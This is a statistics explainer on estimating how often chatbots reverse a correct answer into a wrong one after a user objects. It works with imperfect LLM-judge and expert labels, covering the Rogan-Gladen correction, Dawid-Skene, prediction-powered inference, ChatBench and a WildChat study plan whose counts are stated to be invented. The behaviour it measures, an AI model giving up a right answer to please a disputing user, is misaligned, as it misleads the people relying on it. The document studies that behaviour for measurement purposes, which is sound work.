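Labels from programs, experts, LLM judges and users' reactions are all sometimes wrong, so counting them gives a wrong regressive share. An analyst who knows roughly how often a labeller errs can correct the share. With a few hundred trusted labels, the analyst can also estimate how uncertain the corrected share is.

### How label errors distort a share

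Suppose an LLM judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, so it catches four in five regressive reversals and wrongly flags 15% of the others. In a log of 1,000 reversals, it would produce these counts on average:

| True regressive share | Regressive reversals flagged | Other reversals flagged | Apparent share | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 135 of 900 | 21.5% | 37% |
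| 30% | 240 of 300 | 105 of 700 | 34.5% | 70% |
| 60% | 480 of 600 | 60 of 400 | 54.0% | 89% |

This judge's errors make the estimated regressive share too high when the true share is below about 43% and too low when it is above that. A log with no regressive reversals would appear to have 15%. At a true share of 10%, an analyst who picked flagged cases as examples of harm would be wrong nearly two times in three.

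Measured differences shrink too. If a new version of a chatbot cut the share from 30% to 10%, the judge's counts would show a fall of 13 percentage points instead of 20.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate and gave the adjustment. Write θ for the true regressive share, p for the apparent share, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. The flagged cases are the regressive reversals that the judge caught plus the others that it flagged by mistake:

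p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (Se + Sp − 1) × θ + (1 − Sp),

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the judge above, an apparent share of 34.5% becomes (0.345 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.195 / 0.65, or 30%.

The correction adjusts the overall share, but the analyst still can't tell which 105 of the 345 flags are false. The formula can also return a negative share, which in this example happens whenever the apparent share is below 15%. A slightly negative result may be due to chance, but a strongly negative one suggests that the error rates don't fit this log.

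Statisticians call the denominator, Se + Sp − 1, Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags regressive reversals no more often than other reversals. Because the formula divides by J, it magnifies any error in the apparent share. An error of 2 percentage points becomes about 3 points when J is 0.65 and 20 points when J is 0.1.

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a calibration set, a sample with trusted labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance that includes both sources of uncertainty:

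variance of θ ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

n is the number of reversals the judge labelled, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of regressive and other reversals in the calibration set. If the judge labels 4,000 reversals and the calibration set has 60 regressive and 140 others, the corrected share is 30%, plus or minus 8.2 percentage points. A conventional interval around the raw count would run from 33% to 36%, which looks far more precise but misses the true share. In 10,000 simulated runs with a somewhat different judge, Lee and colleagues also found that intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few settings, while the corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

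### Whether error rates carry over between subjects

Mathematics offers cheap trusted labels, so it is tempting to measure a judge's errors there and apply them to the whole log. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, provides figures that argue against this. The judges read a model's reasoning on multiple-choice questions, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the right option. The table shows how Mistral Large did on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model:

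| Subject | Right answers accepted (sensitivity) | Wrong answers rejected (specificity) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 94.7% | 56.9% | 0.52 |
| Engineering | 65.0% | 79.6% | 0.45 |
| Biology | 98.8% | 39.5% | 0.38 |
| Law | 84.2% | 34.2% | 0.18 |

Qwen answered 30.8% of the law questions correctly, but the judge accepted 69.8% of its answers. Correcting that figure with the error rates from mathematics gives about 52%, still far too high. Using the error rates from law gives 22%, with an interval from 0% to 50%. That interval contains the true 30.8% but is too wide to be of much use.

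The difference may arise because a judge can check a calculation by redoing it but has to rely on memory for the law. Fiedler did not test medicine, and the task was unusual because the judges couldn't see the final answers, so these rates shouldn't be applied elsewhere. They do show that a judge's errors can vary greatly between subjects.

A judge's errors also depend on which model wrote the answers. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on those of Gemma 3 12B, another small open model. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but when Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the error rates measured on Qwen, Gemma came out 33 points less accurate (95% interval: 19 to 49 points less). An analyst who compares two chatbots' regressive shares therefore needs trusted labels for both.

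Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the calibration set and the log have different regressive shares, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. The analyst can therefore include extra regressive reversals in the calibration set.

### Two separate grades or one comparison

One way to label a reversal is to grade the original and revised answers separately as right or wrong. If each grade is correct 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both grades are correct 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Exactly one grade is wrong in 18% of cases, and both are wrong in 1%.

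The effect of grading errors on the regressive share depends on the mix of reversals. A progressive reversal looks regressive only if both grades are wrong, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. A change between two wrong answers looks regressive if the grader wrongly accepts the first and correctly rejects the second, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time. Specificity is therefore 99% in a log where all the non-regressive reversals are progressive, and 95% in a log where half of the non-regressive reversals are progressive and half replace one wrong answer with another. The analyst therefore can't apply the specificity from one log to the other, even though the grader is equally accurate on single answers in both.

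Yanagawa and Gladen (1984), in *Estimating disease rates from a diagnostic test*, warned about this in medicine. When researchers estimate how many people fall ill by giving the same test twice, the rates can be far from the true ones even if the test rarely errs. If 1,000 people stay healthy and the test has a specificity of 95%, about 48 will test negative and then positive, and a study would count them as new cases. Pulipaka and colleagues' false flags are the same kind of error, since the chatbot had never changed its position.

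In a direct comparison, the labeller answers a single question, such as whether the station opened in 1874 or 1878. If exactly one of the dates is right, that answer determines whether each date is correct, so a labeller who is right 90% of the time gives the correct before-and-after label 90% of the time. The labels "neither" and "both acceptable" cover the remaining cases.

The 81% also assumes that the judge's errors on the two answers are independent, which is unlikely when the answers contradict each other. A judge that mistakes 1878 for the correct answer will reject 1874 and accept 1878, getting both grades wrong. More than 81% of its labels would then be right, but more of its mistakes would label a regressive reversal as progressive.

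### What a kappa of 0.52 implies

The kappa of 0.52 between Huang's two judges puts a lower limit on their average error. If each used the two labels equally often, chance agreement was 50%, and turning the kappa formula round gives their observed agreement:

p_o = p_e + kappa × (1 − p_e) = 0.5 + 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.76

They therefore disagreed on 24% of cases. With only two labels, exactly one judge is wrong in each disagreement, so the judges' error rates add up to at least 24% and average at least 12%. The minimum applies only if they never made the same mistake. Otherwise,

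average error = 12% + the share of cases on which both are wrong.

If the judges erred independently and equally often, each would be wrong about 14% of the time. If they shared a false belief on another 10% of cases, their average error rate would be 22%, and kappa would still be 0.52.

A given kappa also implies less disagreement when one label is rare. If both judges call only 20% of cases incorrect, chance agreement is 68%, so the same kappa of 0.52 means that they agree on 85% of cases and their average error rate is at least 8%.

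### The Dawid-Skene model

With three or more labellers, an analyst can estimate each one's error rates without any trusted labels, given a strong assumption. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the method for patient records in which the true response is unavailable. Applied to reversals, it works like this:

1. Start with a guess about each reversal, usually the majority label.
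2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate the regressive share and each labeller's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each reversal is regressive. Labellers with low estimated error rates now count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers settle.

Suppose that the current estimates are a regressive share of 25%, a sensitivity and specificity of 95% for judge A, and 70% for judges B and C. Judge A labels a reversal regressive, and B and C disagree. Step 3 compares two products:

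- If it is regressive: 0.25 × 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0214
- If it is not: 0.75 × 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0184

Under the model, the probability that the reversal is regressive is 0.0214 / (0.0214 + 0.0184), or 54%, so the more reliable judge's label narrowly outweighs the majority's.

Multiplying the judges' rates is justified only if their errors are independent given the true label, so that one judge's mistake does not make another's more or less likely. Three judges choosing between two labels can produce eight patterns of votes, and the frequencies of seven determine the eighth. Those seven frequencies are just enough to estimate the model's seven unknowns (the regressive share, three sensitivities and three specificities), but they leave no data to test the independence assumption. Two judges provide only three frequencies for five unknowns, so the method needs at least three judges.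 It also needs judges who do better than chance, because swapping the two labels throughout would fit the votes equally well.

A majority vote also relies on the judges making independent errors. If three judges are each correct 80% of the time and err independently, all three are correct in 51.2% of cases and exactly two are correct in another 38.4%, so the majority is correct 89.6% of the time. If their errors coincide completely, the majority is correct only 80% of the time. The judges would then agree on every case, kappa would be 1, and the Dawid-Skene model would estimate each judge's error rate as zero.

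Real LLM judges probably fall between these extremes, since models share some errors. Combining an expert, an LLM judge with search and one without it may help more than adding a third judge of the same kind, because their errors have different causes.

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, use agreement between judges only for screening. They checked five LLM judges of a dental hygiene coaching model for missing scores, unusual disagreement and bias towards a judge's own model family, but left accuracy to expert grading, which they had not yet done.

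### Prediction-powered inference

A small sample of trusted labels can correct a large number of cheap ones directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the cheap estimate for the whole dataset and subtract its average error on the trusted sample:

estimate = judge's share in the whole log − (judge's share − experts' share) in the expert sample

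Suppose the judge labels 34.5% of 4,000 reversals regressive. Experts label a random 200 of them and find 62 regressive (31%), while the judge flagged 72 of the same 200 (36%). The judge overcounted by 5 percentage points in this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 4,000 is 34.5% − 5% = 29.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the subtracted term the rectifier.

With n expert labels and N judge labels, the 95% interval is

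estimate ± 1.96 × √( variance of (judge − expert) / n + variance of judge / N ).

When the judge is good, most of the differences between judge and expert are zero, so they vary less than the expert labels do. The sample then measures the rectifier more precisely than it could measure the share. With a poor judge the differences vary more, and the interval can become wider than one from the experts alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight, λ:

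estimate = experts' share + λ × (judge's share in the whole log − judge's share in the expert sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The software chooses the weight that makes the interval narrowest.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods with the Rogan-Gladen correction. Their formulas give the following margins for the judge with 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity, a true share of 30%, 200 expert labels and 4,000 judge labels:

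| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ± 8.2 |
| Expert labels alone | ± 6.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 5.8 |
| The same with the best weight (0.58) | ± 5.0 |

Using the 200 expert labels only to measure the judge's error rates gives a worse estimate than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues, who recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction, found a similar result with real data. They tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on human preferences between chatbot answers from the website Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat one from human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

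But the methods fail under different conditions. Prediction-powered inference in this basic form requires the expert sample and the rest of the log to come from the same population, which a random draw ensures. It can be biased if the trusted labels come from another dataset with a different regressive share. The Rogan-Gladen correction can handle that difference, but only if the judge's error rates are the same in both datasets. An analyst who can label a random sample of the log should use prediction-powered inference, and use the Rogan-Gladen correction only when all the trusted labels come from another dataset.

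*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor judge labels make prediction-powered inference less precise but not invalid. However, the judge's predictions must be independent of the trusted sample. If an analyst rewrites the judge's instructions until its labels match the experts' labels on the 200 trusted cases, the judge will look more accurate on those cases than on the rest of the log, and the interval will be too narrow. The analyst should tune the instructions on a separate set of cases.

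### Reporting results from LLM judges

Fiedler proposes a checklist for reporting results from LLM judges. Researchers should name the quantity they estimate, state whether and how they corrected the judge's labels, and give the size and origin of the calibration set. They should also state which sources of uncertainty their confidence intervals include, since an interval may account for the sampling of test cases but not the calibration set, or may omit variation between repeated runs of the judge. They should report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, each with a confidence interval.

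A comparison of two chatbots also needs the difference in the judge's J between them, because a large difference means that one set of error rates can't be used for both. A small difference doesn't guarantee that one set will work. In mathematics, Fiedler found no clear difference in J, but applying the judge's error rates for one model to both still produced a confident estimate of a gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

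When these figures look bad, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever method gives the most favourable estimate. Analysts can make that kind of selection harder by choosing the method before they see the results.

### ChatBench as a calibration set

Measuring a judge's error rates on reversals requires conversations in which real people dispute a chatbot's answers and the correct answers are known. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) may contain some. In the study, people recruited online used a chatbot to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark. The dataset has 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and 7,336 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B.

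An analyst could find the reversals in these conversations, use the answer key to label each as regressive or not, and have the judge label them without seeing the key. Comparing the two sets of labels would give the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The key has fewer errors than most because Chang and colleagues kept only questions that had passed both an earlier error audit and their own check.

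Some users also answered each question alone before they talked to the chatbot. An analyst could use these earlier answers, which a log almost never records, to measure how often an objection came from someone who had been right. When using the chatbot, these users corrected 54% of their wrong answers and abandoned 10% of their right ones. These percentages describe changes in the users' answers, not reversals by the chatbot.

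ChatBench differs from ordinary use in several ways that could affect a judge's error rates:

- The researchers chose the questions. Participants received $5 plus 10 cents for each right answer, and worked through about a dozen questions in a row, so they may have cared less about the answers than people who ask their own questions.
- The subjects are narrow. Nobody asks about a railway station, a drug dose or a contract.
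- The questions have been public for years, so a judge may have seen the answers in training.
- Both chatbots are old, and error rates can depend on the model that wrote the answers.

The answer key may also not match the question the user asked. Participants often asked a related but different question, or left out information that a mathematics problem needed. They copied the question closely, received an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations. A chatbot's answer may therefore be correct for the user's question and still differ from the key. Before using a reversal for calibration, the analyst should check that the key answers the question the user typed.

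ChatBench may also contain few usable reversals. In pilot studies, participants tended to accept the chatbot's first answer to college mathematics questions without much discussion. ChatBench is therefore better suited to testing a judge's instructions or detecting a judge that is clearly too weak than to providing error rates for WildChat.

### A worked study plan

An analyst wants to estimate the regressive share in English WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. All the counts below are invented.

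1. **Collect the reversals.** After removing duplicates and keeping one reversal per user, the analyst has 4,000. The analyst also checks a random sample of the user turns that the search rejected.
2. **Prepare the judge.** The analyst tunes a blind judge's instructions on 60 other reversals, then runs it on all 4,000 with the claims in both orders.
3. **Divide the reversals into strata.** Strata are groups that the analyst samples separately. Here they depend on the judge's verdict and on whether the dispute concerns mathematics or code.
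4. **Choose the sample size.** *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of trusted labels that a study needs when the number of cheap labels is fixed. It warns that treating cheap labels as trusted ones leads to samples that are too small. This analyst can afford 400 trusted labels and assigns more of them to strata that are large or hard to predict.
5. **Obtain trusted labels.** Computation settles what it can in mathematics and code, and pairs of blind experts label the rest. At the rates assumed earlier, the 320 cases outside the two mathematics and code strata would cost about $24,000.
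6. **Keep undecidable cases.** The analyst doesn't replace them with easier ones, because that would change the population.

The results are:

| Stratum | Reversals | Sampled | Found regressive | Undecidable | Projected regressive | Projected undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code, judged regressive | 200 | 40 | 28 | 2 | 140 | 10 |
| Mathematics and code, judged not regressive | 600 | 40 | 3 | 2 | 45 | 30 |
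| Other subjects, judged regressive | 900 | 120 | 60 | 12 | 450 | 90 |
| Other subjects, judged not regressive | 1,700 | 130 | 13 | 13 | 170 | 170 |
| Judge could not determine | 600 | 70 | 14 | 28 | 120 | 240 |
| Total | 4,000 | 400 | 118 | 57 | 925 | 540 |

The projections reweight the sample to match the log, so 28 of 40 in the first row becomes 140 of 200. The projected total of 925 gives a regressive share of 23.1%. Dividing 118 by 400 without reweighting would give 29.5%, which is too high.

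This calculation uses the judge's labels in much the same way as prediction-powered inference with the best weight, but it also allows for undecidable cases and different sampling rates. For each stratum, let W be its share of the log, r the proportion of its sample found regressive and n its sample size. The standard error is

√( sum of W² × r(1 − r)/n ) = 1.8 percentage points,

so the 95% interval runs from 19.5% to 26.7%. A simple random sample of 400 would have given a margin of about 4.1 points instead of 3.6. The judge's labels were therefore worth roughly 130 extra expert labels.

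That interval counts every undecidable case as not regressive. Counting them all as regressive gives (925 + 540) / 4,000 = 36.6%, with an upper confidence limit of 40.9%. The widest defensible range runs from the lower limit of the first calculation to the upper limit of the second. If undecidable cases were regressive at the same rate as the decided ones in their stratum, the share would be 27.1%.

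The same sample also measures the judge. It flagged a projected 590 of the 925 reversals found regressive, a sensitivity of 64%. Among the projected 2,535 that were clearly not regressive, it avoided flagging 2,125, a specificity of 84%. The analyst could report:

We estimate that 23% of 4,000 reversals found in English WildChat conversations were demonstrably regressive (95% interval 20% to 27%). We could not decide a further 14%. The regressive share lies between 20% and 41%, allowing for sampling error and for anywhere from none to all of the undecidable cases being regressive. We treat the trusted labels as correct, and these figures do not cover reversals that our search missed.

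Experts also make mistakes, so even the trusted labels are imperfect. If those labels had 95% sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan-Gladen correction would lower the estimated regressive share from 23.1% to (0.231 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90, or about 20%. That change is nearly as large as the sampling margin, and labelling more reversals to the same standard would not reduce it.
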